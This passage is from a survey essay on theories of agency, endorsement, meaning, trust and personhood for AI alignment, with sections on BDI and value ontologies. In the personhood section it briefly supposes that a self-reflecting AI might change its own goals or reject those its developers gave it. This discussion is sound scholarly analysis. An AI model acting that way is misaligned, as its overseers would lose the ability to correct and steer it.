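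Suppose the air pressure falls on half of all mornings. It rains on 70 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the others, so it rains on 40 per cent of days overall. Alice knows these figures but has no barometer, so she forecasts 40 per cent every day. Bob has a barometer, and forecasts 70 per cent when the pressure has fallen and 10 per cent when it hasn't. Whichever forecast Alice supposes Bob has made, her own probability moves to match it, so she endorses his forecasts. But when Bob has seen the pressure fall, he learns nothing new from Alice's forecast of 40 per cent and stays at 70, so he doesn't endorse hers.

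One commenter found it easier to think of endorsement as agreement between two probability distributions, which would make it symmetrical. Demski replied that the asymmetry matters, because people who could endorse only opinions identical to their own could never improve. Alice can endorse Bob's forecasts without thinking he is infallible. When he forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, she expects three days in ten to be dry. She can also learn from him without endorsing him. If he said 90 per cent instead of 70 whenever the pressure fell, his forecasts would be just as informative, but she would believe 70 when he said 90.

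The quotation marks in the formula stand for Alice's interpretation of Bob's forecast, which reaches her as a sound or a number on a screen and which she has to read as a probability of rain. Demski admits that the notation hides this translation, and I think the gap is serious. The formula needs a rule about which translations to allow, because otherwise Alice can read Bob's "90" as 70 and endorse him after all. She can do the same with anything that carries information about rain, by reading each of its states as the probability she would assign on seeing it, so the growth rings of a tree would contain beliefs about past rainfall.

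### Agency as trust without prediction

Demski extends endorsement from beliefs to choices. He takes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but she can predict that they will arrive. Yudkowsky measured the friend's optimising power by comparing the result with a baseline, such as a car that turns at random. Demski objects that the visitor doesn't believe the car will end up somewhere random. To construct the baseline, someone has to remove the friend's competence from the visitor's beliefs and leave the rest alone, which requires already knowing where the agent is.

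Endorsement works with her actual beliefs. Write C_A(U | E) for the option Alice would choose if she were pursuing the utility function U and knew E. She sees Bob as an agent pursuing U if

C_A(U | "Bob chooses a") = a

for whatever he chooses. If the friend turns left, the visitor concludes that left is the way to the airport, and in his place she would turn left too. She needn't want to go there herself. If U happens to be her own utility function, Demski calls the endorsement "absolute". He speculates that this has some connection with corrigibility, since an Alice who absolutely endorsed Bob's actions should be content to let him rewrite her source code.

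The definition also rules out the claim that the chess player wants to lose and is terrible at it, because nobody trying to lose would copy her moves. But it does so by counting only goals that a system is good at pursuing, which is itself a normative assumption.

Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation by what the score U depends on. In *selection*, U depends only on the option chosen, while in *control* it depends on the wider world. A program that searches for a ten-digit prime is selecting, because anyone can check the number without looking at anything else. A smart thermostat is controlling if its goal is the temperature of the whole house, which it has to estimate. We can redescribe the thermostat as selecting whichever of "on" and "off" has the higher expected score, but the scoring function then has to include everything it uses to predict the temperature, so what looked like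 its beliefs become part of its goal. Demski suspects that moving between these descriptions could help researchers find out what a system knows but isn't reporting, though he has no result showing this.

### Weak agents and rival advisers

Commenters pointed out that the definition seems to recognise only agents at least as capable as the observer. If Alice plays better chess than Bob, she won't copy his moves, so she doesn't see him as trying to win. One commenter said that children are clearly agents, although adults do nearly everything better. Demski answered that children often surprise adults while pursuing their own aims. An observer can also judge from a "smaller" perspective, with less information or computing power. Another commenter said the result depends on how we describe the options, because an adult who had to choose the angle of every joint in a child's arm would probably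 do worse than the child.

These replies preserve the definition, but they make agency depend on the observer's abilities. That may be acceptable for safety work, where the systems of concern are the ones that outperform their observers.

Demski also wanted to measure degrees of trust. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still adopt Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but not the other way round. He expected this to put advisers in a consistent order, though he hadn't checked. A commenter found a counterexample in which you have to guess how a hidden coin landed:

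- Yan is right three times in four.
- Zoe is right 99 times in 100.
- Xavier knows nothing about the coin but tells you whether Zoe is wrong.

You would follow Yan over Xavier, whose remark is useless unless you know Zoe's guess. You would follow Zoe over Yan, because she is right 97 per cent of the time when they disagree. But you wouldn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because if he says she is wrong, you should choose the opposite of her guess. Demski found the example interesting and wondered whether some other measure would give a consistent order.

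### Meaning as purpose

Demski wanted endorsement to explain *reference*, the relation between a symbol and what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the family of theories he draws on, in which the content of a mental representation depends partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. In these theories, a thing's function is usually what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. In his earlier essay *Teleosemantics!*, Demski puts less weight on biology and says that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

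This explains why a map is about the hills and not the other way round, although each carries information about the other. The map-maker altered the map to fit the hills. The same idea also suggests the missing rule about translations. Tree rings carry information about rain, but nothing adjusted them to record it, so they have no meaning in this sense.

The theory also allows for false beliefs, since a mark on a highway in the drone's map can still mean "the customer's address" if whoever made the map was trying to mark that address. It supports Filan's distinction between beliefs and desires as well, because it defines a belief's content by what the system has adjusted the belief to fit.

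Lies are harder to explain. A liar who says "I am very wealthy" chooses the words for their effect on the listener, so the liar's purpose doesn't give them their meaning. Demski says the meaning comes from the linguistic community, which corrects misused words and discourages lies. Because communities differ, he makes meaning relative to whoever is doing the optimising. For example, scientists can mean something different by "theory" than other people do.

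Philosophers test such theories with Swampman, a perfectly formed human who assembles by chance in a swamp and so has no evolutionary history. James Diacoumis pointed out that Swampman's thoughts have never undergone any optimisation. In response, *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two readings of "optimised":

| If meaning depends on... | Swampman's thoughts | "1+1=2" spelled by chance in gas molecules |
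|---|---|---|
| A history of optimisation | Mean nothing at first, but may acquire meaning as his brain corrects them | Means nothing |
| A structure that optimisation would predict | Mean what ours do | Means that one plus one is two |

Demski thinks either choice is defensible. For the historical reading, he cites the philosopher David Papineau, who argues that a theory of meaning has to fit only what actually exists. In the same way, imagining another liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute "water is H₂O". A commenter offered a way to accept Swampman and reject the gas. In a frog, the visual system produces a state when a fly passes, and the motor system uses that state to aim the tongue. Swampman has systems that produce and use states in this way, but the gas doesn't. The commenter conceded that one state might have several possible users, which would leave its meaning unsettled.

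### Legitimacy and trust

Endorsement describes how any agent might regard another, whatever either of them wants. Demski adds *legitimacy* for what people actually care about, and says it relates to endorsement as goodness relates to utility. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, as correct proofs and well-conducted science do, whereas taking a pill that makes you want to murder people is not a legitimate way to change your mind.

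Legitimacy and endorsement can differ. A child forced to do maths homework may endorse it only years later, after coming to love maths. Demski would prefer to align AI with legitimacy, but he suspects that developers can aim only at particular forms of endorsement and hope these are close enough. He also thinks it would be wrong to build a powerful AI that overrode people's endorsement for the sake of legitimacy, since its designers would be imposing their own guess on everyone else. Demski gives examples of legitimacy but does not define it, although the ethical part of his account is supposed to rest on it.

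*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is about leaving another agent alone rather than copying its choice. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. If an agent trusts its later self, its safety properties should last. The paper aims for results that apply even when the first agent can't predict what the second will do, as in the airport example.

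Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decision that it would have to trust.

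An agent that decides one step at a time may also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and may earn only 5 dollars. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem assumes that such failures don't occur. Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to assuming the self-trust they wanted to explain, and they call their results sketches.

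Their framework also assumes a known utility function. *Seeking Collaborators* outlines Demski's wider programme, which he hopes will cover people who are unsure of their own values and cases where people and machines don't share concepts, though he calls his ideas about the second murky. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a more specific project. It models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner with limited computing power and AI progress as another, to study when the first should trust the second.

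### Alignment through mental phenomena

Gordon Worley, who writes about the philosophy of AI alignment, argues that researchers shouldn't restrict themselves to methods that treat a future AI as mindless, because nobody knows whether it will have mental states. If it does have a mind, they could try to keep its concepts and values in line with human interests as both change. Worley thinks there is evidence that methods that treat the AI as mindless will probably fail, while the only objections he sees to methods that address a mind are unresolved arguments about what minds are.

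A critic objected that Worley's example of such a method, de Blanc's work on ontological crises, doesn't require a mind. The critic imagined a computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. The computer searches for a pattern that will produce exactly 100 gliders, which are small travelling shapes, and then replaces itself with that pattern. We can say it has an ontology (a grid of cells) and a value (100 gliders), which is all the mathematics requires.

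Worley replied with the example of a program that counts the letter "a" in a file. Its counter matches the number of a's, but only the programmer interprets it that way. The program doesn't understand what it is counting. For Worley, having a mind means being the subject of *intentional* phenomena, which are states that are about something. He thought the critic was reading human interpretations into machines that might lack such states.

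The critic is right about de Blanc, whose method adjusts tables of probabilities until movements and sensor readings match. Worley's reply also leaves "mind" unexplained, because he gives no test for when a state is about something from the system's own point of view. His panpsychism makes a test harder to find, since he thinks even the letter-counter has some minimal purpose. The absence of evidence against a method means little if nobody has described the method. Worley agreed that he might need to do more to show his approach was feasible.

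### Personal and universal concepts

Another proposal aims to define alignment precisely without defining a mind. It treats a concept as a function that classifies information, for example as "apple" or "not apple". A *personal* concept can use only what one agent perceives, while a *universal* concept can use the complete state of the universe. Agents have to think in personal concepts but want results in the world, so they rely on matching pairs of personal and universal concepts.

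A match can be accurate without being robust. Suppose a drone identifies yards as green patches, and 95 out of 100 green patches in town are yards. If it lands on a green patch at random, it will be right 95 per cent of the time. But if it looks for the greenest patch, it may land on the same artificial football pitch every time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

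On this account, an AI is partially aligned with a person if some universal concept both faithfully translates a personal concept the person values and robustly matches the personal concept the AI is pursuing. Researchers can test robustness by counting how often the match fails as the AI tries harder, in a simulation where they know the true state of everything.

These frameworks can't yet test whether a translation between concepts is faithful. The universal concept "whatever would make this person think there is an apple" fits the person's concept perfectly, but an AI that pursued it could supply convincing fakes. The proposal introduces "faithful translation" to exclude this case but doesn't specify what it means. Teleosemantics may help, because a person's concept of an apple was presumably shaped to track fruit and not pictures of fruit. It is less clear what shaped their concept of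 fairness. One commenter asked how an inaccessible standard could help with ethics, where no one has the answers. The reply was that people compare a process with their own model of the truth and hope it is good enough.

### Conditions for being a person

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person and reviews the evidence that language models meet them.

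The first is *agency*, which Ward states in two ways that he regards as essentially equivalent: it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the system adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The thermostat example suggests that the two can differ, since attributing a goal to the thermostat predicted its behaviour well, but it didn't adapt to the rewiring. Ward considers the evidence on language models mixed, because they perform well on many general tasks but may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt.

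A person also needs *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and must be able to use it to communicate. Ward draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a courier who means something by shouting "Pizza!" intends the customer to recognise that the courier intends them to respond. In the tests Ward reviews, language models sometimes outperformed people at tasks such as recognising irony and false beliefs, but the results depended heavily on how researchers phrased the prompts. Philosophers disagree about whether language requires such layered intentions. According to Jacob's *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Ruth Millikan rejects Grice's kind of psychological mechanism and instead explains why people keep reproducing conventional signs.

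*Self-awareness*, the last condition, has four parts:

| Ability | Example | Evidence in Ward's review |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about oneself | Which model am I? | Better than chance, worse than people |
| Knowing that they apply to oneself | Realising that the trail of sugar in the shop comes from your own bag | Some related abilities |
| Introspection | Describing one's habits without having read about them | Models trained to make risky choices could say that they did |
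| Self-reflection | Asking whether one's goals are worth having, and changing them | No known tests |

Ward puts most weight on self-reflection. The usual arguments about AI risk assume a system with fixed goals, but a person can ask how they came to have a goal and whether they still endorse it. An AI that could do this might change its own goals, which would make it harder to align. If people coerced it, it might also have a reason to reject the goals they gave it.

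This conflicts with the simplest theory of trust. An agent that judges every change by its present utility function has no reason to want a different one, as long as it is rewarded only for what it does. A person in Ward's sense needs another standard, such as a preference about which preferences to have. Ward says nobody has worked out what such a standard would mean for an AI, or whether reasoning within a conversation would be enough to produce it. He doesn't claim his three conditions are sufficient for personhood. It is unclear, for instance, whether two copies of the same model would be one person or two.

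### What each proposal takes as basic

| Basic concept | What it is used to define | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Agency and meaning | Belief, the permitted translations, legitimacy |
| Purpose | Meaning, including false belief | Whether purpose depends on history or structure |
| Mental phenomena | Alignment for an AI with a mind | What a mind is and how to detect one |
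| The complete state of the universe | Alignment between agents that perceive different things | Faithful translation |
| Agency, theory of mind and self-awareness | Which systems might be persons | Self-reflection in an AI, and what else a person needs |

Endorsement is the most ambitious of these frameworks, but combining it with purpose is circular. Whether Alice endorses Bob depends on how she translates his states. If the purpose of those states determines the translation, we need to know what optimised them, and Demski defines optimisation in terms of endorsement. The circularity need not be vicious, since a translation could be supported by how well everything fits together, but the framework doesn't yet show that only one translation would fit. Demski also takes the concept of belief from other theories for now, and hopes to prove later that capable agents must have beliefs.

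These proposals all keep the usual vocabulary of beliefs and goals. Sahil, a researcher whose conversations with Demski shaped the endorsement framework, questions more of it than they do. In *What, if not agency?*, Demski explains Sahil's doubts about viewing AI as an automated human, and suggests that "one agent aligned with another" may not be a natural concept. The alternative is "co-agency", in which developers design AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. An inspector of a co-agentic drone would ask what its owner can do with it before asking what goals it has.

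## Machine-readable ontologies of agents and values

The frameworks discussed so far are meant for human readers, but knowledge engineers also write vocabularies that software can reason with. A program can use such a vocabulary to trace a decision back to the beliefs behind it, for example. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the mental states of agents.

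### Bratman's theory of intention

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman described human practical reasoning in terms of belief, desire and intention. Someone may want to go to the cinema tonight and also want to finish an essay. Neither desire commits them to anything. Once they decide to finish the essay, they have an intention and can start planning where to work and when to eat. In Zuppiroli and colleagues' summary of Bratman's theory, beliefs and desires lead to intentions, which directly cause action.

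Computer scientists turned the theory into the Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) model, a design for software agents. Rao and Georgeff developed a practical version in which an agent's beliefs concern only the current state of the world and can't contain "or" or "if". A delivery drone could believe that the yard is empty, but not that either the yard or the driveway is empty. A plan counts as a special kind of belief about how to reach a future state.

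Developers have since built BDI agents on many platforms, which often can't read one another's data. The BDI Ontology is meant to give these platforms a common vocabulary.

### Building the vocabulary

Zuppiroli and colleagues started from short stories about a student called Mark. In one, Mark believes he has passed all his exams so far. When he gets a notice that he has failed one, he gives up that belief, forms a desire to retake the exam and rearranges his study plan.

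They derived 18 *competency questions* from such stories, which the finished ontology must answer, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what triggered a mental process, and which mental states an agent had at a given time. The questions also limit the ontology's scope. None of them concerns how strongly Mark believes something, and the published axioms do not cover degrees of belief. Someone would have to extend the vocabulary to record that a drone is 69 per cent confident it is above a highway.

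The next step was to look for existing work to reuse. The BDI Ontology takes its most general categories, such as event and description, from an older ontology called DOLCE. It also reuses small ready-made patterns for plans, time and the sources of information. This saves work and lets software connect the new vocabulary to other data that uses DOLCE.

The result has 22 classes (kinds of thing) and 71 relations between them. These are the main ones:

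| Class | What belongs to it | Main relations |
|---|---|---|
| World state | A situation in the agent's environment | Agents perceive it, and mental states refer to it |
| Belief | Something the agent takes to be true | Motivates a desire and supports an intention |
| Desire | Something the agent would like | A belief motivates it |
| Intention | A commitment to act | Fulfils a desire and specifies a plan |
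| Plan | An ordered series of tasks | Addresses a goal |
| Goal | A description of what the agent is to bring about | Several agents can have the same one |
| Mental process | A piece of reasoning | Generates, modifies or suppresses a mental state |
| Justification | Evidence or a reason | Justifies a mental state or process |

The ontology also has 288 logical axioms, written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). One of them is

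Intention ⊑ ∃fulfils.Desire

where ⊑ means "is included in" and ∃ means "at least one". In words, every intention fulfils at least one desire. Another axiom makes belief, desire and intention mutually exclusive.

To test the ontology, Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote a database query for each competency question and compared the results with the answers they expected. Engineers can also run a *reasoner*, a program that draws conclusions from the axioms and checks for contradictions.

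### From a belief to a plan

Data in this vocabulary consists of *triples*, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Belief 1 – motivates – Desire 1". In one of the published examples, a language model wrote triples about an imaginary agent with "check into hotel" on its to-do list:

1. The agent *believes* that it is at home on a weekend morning.
2. This belief motivates a *desire* to do a task that suits the place it is in.
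3. To fulfil the desire, it forms an *intention* not to check into the hotel while it is at home. The justification is that checking in requires being at the hotel.
4. The intention specifies a *plan* to do something at home instead, which addresses the goal "do the right task for the location".

The published triples spell the relation between the intention and the desire "fulfills", while the ontology's axioms spell it "fulfils". A person can still follow this chain, but a program will treat the two spellings as different relations unless someone declares them equivalent. Until then, a query that uses the axioms' spelling will not find the desire behind this intention.

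In a second example, a banking app notifies an agent that Ghadeh has requested 250 dollars. The agent comes to believe this, desires to pay her and forms an intention to do so. The triples include no plan, even though one of the axioms requires every intention to specify one. A reasoner wouldn't report an error, because OWL makes an *open-world assumption*, under which a missing statement may still be true. It would infer that the agent has an unrecorded plan. This is sensible when data is incomplete, but the reasoner can't tell an agent with an unrecorded plan from one with no plan.

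### What a consistency check proves

Suppose an engineer describes a thermostat with three axioms, the first two from the BDI Ontology. R is the thermostat's current temperature reading.

1. Every belief motivates at least one desire.
2. Nothing is both a belief and a desire.
3. R is a belief.

Axioms are consistent if some possible arrangement of things would make them all true. An arrangement containing only R and a desire D, with R motivating D, does this, so the consistency check succeeds.

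However, the reasoner's check doesn't depend on what the words mean. If we replaced "belief" with "umbrella", "desire" with "umbrella stand" and "motivates" with "is standing in", all three axioms would be true of a hallway that contains one umbrella in one stand. So the check proves that the axioms are consistent, but it can't show that the engineer has defined "belief" correctly.

The check doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs either, because the engineer asserted this in the third axiom. If R were a pattern of activity in a neural network, the check would succeed in the same way, even if nobody had examined the network.

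The first axiom looks false. Most people believe that Paris is the capital of France without wanting anything because of it. If the engineer added a fourth axiom, "R motivates no desire", the reasoner would report a contradiction, but it couldn't determine which axiom to give up. Without such an axiom, the reasoner finds no contradiction, because it infers that each belief of this kind motivates some desire that isn't in the data.

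### Experiments with the BDI Ontology

Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology helps a language model reason about mental states. They started with more than 10,000 to-do items, which people had labelled with where and when they would usually do them. They kept 47 items on which the labels largely agreed and used them to write nine tests on spotting contradictions and four on describing mental states in triples. They ran GPT-4o on each test with and without the ontology in its prompt.

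In two of the nine tests, the model found contradictions with the ontology that it had missed without it. In the other seven, it reached the same conclusions both times. One test listed "check into hotel" at home, "buy new water filters" at work and "workflow meeting" in a public place. The model recognised the hotel problem both times, but it counted buying filters at work as a contradiction only when it had the ontology. This is a doubtful success, since people can order water filters from the office. The labels record where people usually do things, and doing something in an unusual place isn't a contradiction.

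In the four description tests, the model produced plausible triples when it had the ontology. Zuppiroli and colleagues present their results only as a proof of feasibility. They note that the sample is small, that they judged some results qualitatively and that the improvement may come from the longer prompt rather than the ontology. They also point out that no axiom forbids conflicting intentions. They deliberately omitted such an axiom so that an agent can consider incompatible options before committing to one, but as a result a reasoner won't report an inconsistency if a drone intends both to land in the yard and to stay in the air.

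The second line of work connects the ontology to SEMAS, a platform that runs rule-based agents. Each rule has a triggering belief, further conditions and a list of actions. In an earlier project that used a preliminary version of the ontology, researchers converted about 100,000 triples about Italian scholars and their co-authors into agents' beliefs. When a scholar was a top author with suitable co-authors, a rule started a plan to look for an advantageous university affiliation. The system then wrote its conclusions back as triples. This shows that a working program can use the ontology's vocabulary, but Zuppiroli and colleagues report no comparison with agents that lacked it.

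The word "belief" is easier to justify for SEMAS than for GPT-4o. A SEMAS agent's beliefs are entries in a database that its rules use, so changing an entry can change what the agent does. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard that a system must use its representations. GPT-4o's triples describe an imaginary agent and don't record anything in GPT-4o's own network.

### An ontology of human values

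Value awareness engineering is the building of agents that represent human values explicitly and reason about them. Researchers in this field use words like "norm" and "alignment" in different senses, and *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to give them a common vocabulary. The ontology's core, written in OWL, covers agents, norms, outcomes, values and statements. It also includes seven rules in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which adds if-then rules to OWL. Such a rule can let software infer, for example, that if safety matters more than quiet and quiet matters more than speed, then safety matters more than speed.

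The ontology imports a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of Basic Human Values, but it treats a value merely as an abstract concept. The substance comes from three existing proposals, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues each encoded as an extension of the core. Suppose a town wants to know whether a ban on night flights by drones supports the value of quiet:

| Proposal | How it would assess the ban | Concepts encoded | Axioms per concept |
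|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra | By how quiet the town would be under the ban | 8 | 100 |
| Osman and d'Inverno | By dividing "quiet" into narrower concepts until it reaches something measurable, such as decibels at midnight | 14 | 52 |
| Serramia and co-authors | By how far the ban itself promotes quiet, whatever its results | 27 | 25 |

The first proposal is consequentialist, since it judges norms by their outcomes. The third is deontological, meaning that norms and actions have a moral status of their own. The second isn't committed to either view.

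Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues checked that the ontology covered their competency questions, scanned it for common design mistakes and ran a reasoner on it. They also take the falling number of axioms per concept as a sign that each proposal reused more of the core. They may be right, but the counts include the worked examples from the original papers, and they say these details accounted for most of the axioms in the first case.

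OWL couldn't always do the arithmetic needed to combine scores, for example to estimate how well a set of norms aligns with a value over many simulated histories. The reasoner also couldn't determine which sets of norms were free of conflicts, because under the open-world assumption an unrecorded conflict might always exist.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues emphasise that they could represent opposing moral views without logical inconsistency. This is possible because the ontology records many evaluations as statements that some agent makes. "Alice states that the ban supports quiet" is consistent with "Bob states that it doesn't". The vocabulary is useful for storing their disagreement in one database, but it doesn't help them decide who is right.

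### Ethical theories in SUMO

zariuq (2022), in *Formalization of Ethical Theory*, set out to define the main ethical theories precisely enough for a theorem prover to use, partly to support reasoning about AI safety. The definitions build on IEEE's *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)*, a free general-purpose vocabulary with more than 20,000 concepts. This meant that "organ transplant" needed only a short definition as a kind of surgery.

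The test case is a surgeon who could save a dying patient with an organ from a healthy one. zariuq wrote one rule for each theory and had a theorem prover work out what follows:

- *Deontology.* The surgery happens if the healthy patient gives informed consent.
- *Virtue ethics.* It happens if there is consent and the surgeon is practically wise.
- *Utilitarianism.* It happens if, and only if, utility would be higher afterwards.

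Only the utilitarian rule specifies when the surgery doesn't happen. The deontological rule doesn't specify what the surgeon does without consent, the case that makes the dilemma hard. zariuq would have preferred to state what the surgeon is *permitted* to do, but the available provers didn't handle that kind of logic well. The proofs are correct, but like the consistency check, they can't show that the rules represent the theories accurately.

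### IEEE's standard for ethical robots

A much larger group produced IEEE 7007, an industry standard published in 2021. IEEE (2021) recommends it as a guideline for developers and as a reference vocabulary for communication between engineers and ethicists. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini et al., 2023), written by some of the standard's contributors, explains its contents. The standard consists of five linked ontologies. One defines general terms, and the others cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency, and what happens when a robot violates a norm.

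In this vocabulary, an agent acts by carrying out plans, which should satisfy norms that some ethical theory prescribes. The standard doesn't specify the theory or the norms, so developers have to supply their own. In Houghtaling and colleagues' example, a robot advises rescue teams during a flood. It must recommend sending emergency services to high-risk areas, and it must not recommend evacuating people to an unsafe area. The second norm becomes a rule that disables the action "evacuate to this area" whenever the data marks the area as unsafe, so the rule is reliable only if the data is accurate.

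However, the standard isn't neutral on every ethical question. Its axioms make it impossible to hold a robot responsible for violating a norm if it acted alone. If a care robot fails to deliver medicine, the company that designed the robot might be responsible. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that robots have no legal personality and can't tell right from wrong. That may be true of today's care robots, but anyone who thinks an AI system could become a person, as Ward does, would want to change those axioms.

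### Whether explicit definitions help

Defenders of these vocabularies can accept that a consistency check proves little and still argue that an ontology makes a community's assumptions explicit, so that anyone can inspect and correct them. A critic of IEEE 7007 can identify the axioms about responsibility and propose replacements. Likewise, we could object to the doubtful axiom about beliefs and desires only because Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote it down.

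*ApplE* (2025), an ontology of applied ethics, provides another example. One of its axioms is

Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥

where ⊓ means "and" and ⊥ means "nothing". The accompanying explanation is that the three theories have nothing in common. But the axiom excludes only things that belong to all three classes at once, so an ethical theory could still be both consequentialist and deontological. To rule that out, the ontology would need an axiom for each pair.

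Such a slip is easy to find and correct, but it is harder to decide whether it should be corrected. zariuq conjectures that each type of ethical theory can express the other two, for example by turning moral rules into a utility function. If so, it may be a mistake to insist that the classes can't overlap. The notation clarifies what the disagreement is about, but people still have to settle it by argument.

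### Use in AI safety

AI safety researchers seem to make little use of these vocabularies. zariuq's project is explicitly about AI safety, but by November 2024 only one GitHub user had bookmarked it and nobody had copied it to build on. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues justify their ontology partly by citing Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who argued that a machine needs the right concepts to learn human values. However, he meant concepts inside the machine, whereas their ontology contains concepts that people have written down.

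Interest in these ontologies may grow as more AI agents work together. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, name "ontology engineering" as a future direction for systems of many language-model agents, and list goal formation and value alignment among its topics. Beaumont, Yan and Collier (2025), in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, propose a vocabulary that would let different kinds of agent explain themselves to one another. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian could explain why to the car behind, which can't see the pedestrian.

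Two BDI agents could exchange such explanations in terms of beliefs and intentions, but a BDI agent and a language model might have to use broader categories, which Beaumont and colleagues call constraints, whats, hows and wishes. Beliefs and intentions are both "whats", so "there is a pedestrian" and "I am going to brake" fall into the same category, and Bratman's distinction between belief and intention is lost. Beaumont and colleagues list this possible loss of meaning as an open problem. They also class goals as wishes, alongside desires, while the BDI Ontology treats a goal as a description that isn't part of anyone's mind. Anyone combining the two vocabularies would first have to decide what "goal" means.

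The BDI Ontology could be useful for Chalmers's proposed thought log because it already has places to record when a belief began, what justified it and which intention it supported. Someone would need to add degrees of confidence, and to use probes and experiments to find out which states of a neural network to enter as beliefs.

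## Whether one theory of agency is possible

Expected utility, active inference, the causal test for agents and Demski's endorsement define agents differently. They may be partial views of one unfinished theory, in which case researchers should try to finish it. If no such theory exists, researchers would do better to learn which framework suits which system.

### Confusion and ignorance

*We are confused about agency* takes its title from a phrase common among agent foundations researchers, who often use it to argue for delaying advanced AI until the mathematics improves. The essay concludes, with about 65 per cent confidence, that the phrase is wrong. Confusion is worse than ignorance because confused people lack the concepts to ask the right question. People who don't know how far away the Moon is are merely ignorant, since they have the concept of distance and need only a measurement.

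The author thinks the study of agency is mostly past that stage. Statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all describe agents, and they share powerful tools such as probability. Together, these fields can very likely define most of the concepts needed to study agency, though it is hard for one person to learn them all well enough to see the connections. The remaining problems are narrower. For example, nobody knows how to build a powerful learning system whose stored knowledge people can read, or exactly what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

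The essay's series, *Meta-theory of rationality*, asks what makes a theory of rationality useful. People might want a theory for building agents, for describing existing ones or for becoming better agents themselves, and one theory may not serve all three purposes. For example, a designer can use expected utility to choose the better of two routes, but it describes people with biases poorly. The series also asks how elegant we should expect algorithms for intelligence to be. According to the essay, there is probably no very clean theory of *bounded* agents, meaning those with limited computing power, and this is the main point in dispute.

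### Biology before Darwin

The author's model for such a field is biology, where all living things share some principles but work by many mechanisms. In the comments, tsvibt, who proposed the hermeneutic net, provisionally accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. Biologists before Darwin also had plenty of knowledge and useful concepts. Once Linnaeus had given them a system for classifying species, one of them might have announced that biology was no longer confused. Biologists in 1900 had the theory of evolution but didn't know about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. tsvibt guesses that today's biologists lack other concepts just as basic. If he is right, a field can seem to have plenty of concepts while lacking the most important ones.

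The essay's author replied that biology before Darwin couldn't even partly answer some of its central questions, such as where species come from. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck did have a partly correct explanation of how species become suited to their surroundings, although its mechanism was wrong. The author treated Lamarck and Darwin as contemporaries, which would mean that biology had only a partial answer for a short time. But Lamarck published his theory in 1809, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Biologists therefore had a partial answer with the wrong mechanism for fifty years, and the theory of agency could be in the same position now.

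The two sides disagree less about what already exists. The author claims that someone could assemble a unified picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse. tsvibt called this a low bar, and both thought that such a picture would not be enough to align an AI. Another commenter suggested that alignment might require the level of mastery a biologist would need to build working mitochondria from scratch.

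### Einstein or the Moon landing

One critic said that the essay had misunderstood the phrase. According to the critic, researchers who call themselves confused mean that the current paradigm, expected utility, has anomalies that point to a much better one. The critic thinks physicists before Einstein would have been wrong to argue that their equations already used space and time successfully, and that anyone still confused should work on problems of practical importance.

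The author answered that Einstein began with a specific problem: observers moving steadily relative to one another all measure the same speed for light. The author added that outside physics, one elegant theory rarely replaces another. The author also considers AI safety an engineering problem, closer to landing a person on the Moon than to inventing relativity. A defender of the search for a new paradigm replied that AI safety research is at about the stage rocketry had reached in 1903, when Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation. If that is right, it is too early to engineer a solution.

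The Einstein analogy has another weakness. Measurements of the speed of light conflicted with what physicists expected. Some of the main complaints about expected utility are that it rules out too little, since it fits a drone circling a lamppost, or that it leaves out how much computation a decision takes. These are good reasons to want a better theory, but they aren't conflicting measurements that researchers can work from, and they may not have a common solution.

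### The limit argument

A more mathematical argument in the same thread concerns theories of agents with a bound b on their computing power. As b grows, a comprehensive theory should turn into a theory of agents with no bound, and if it doesn't, it is probably wrong. Similarly, relativity's formula for momentum, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), approaches the older formula, mv, when the speed v is small compared with the speed of light c. For an aircraft at 300 metres per second, the two differ by about one part in two trillion.

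We can write the condition for agents as

U(π_b) → U(π*) as b → ∞

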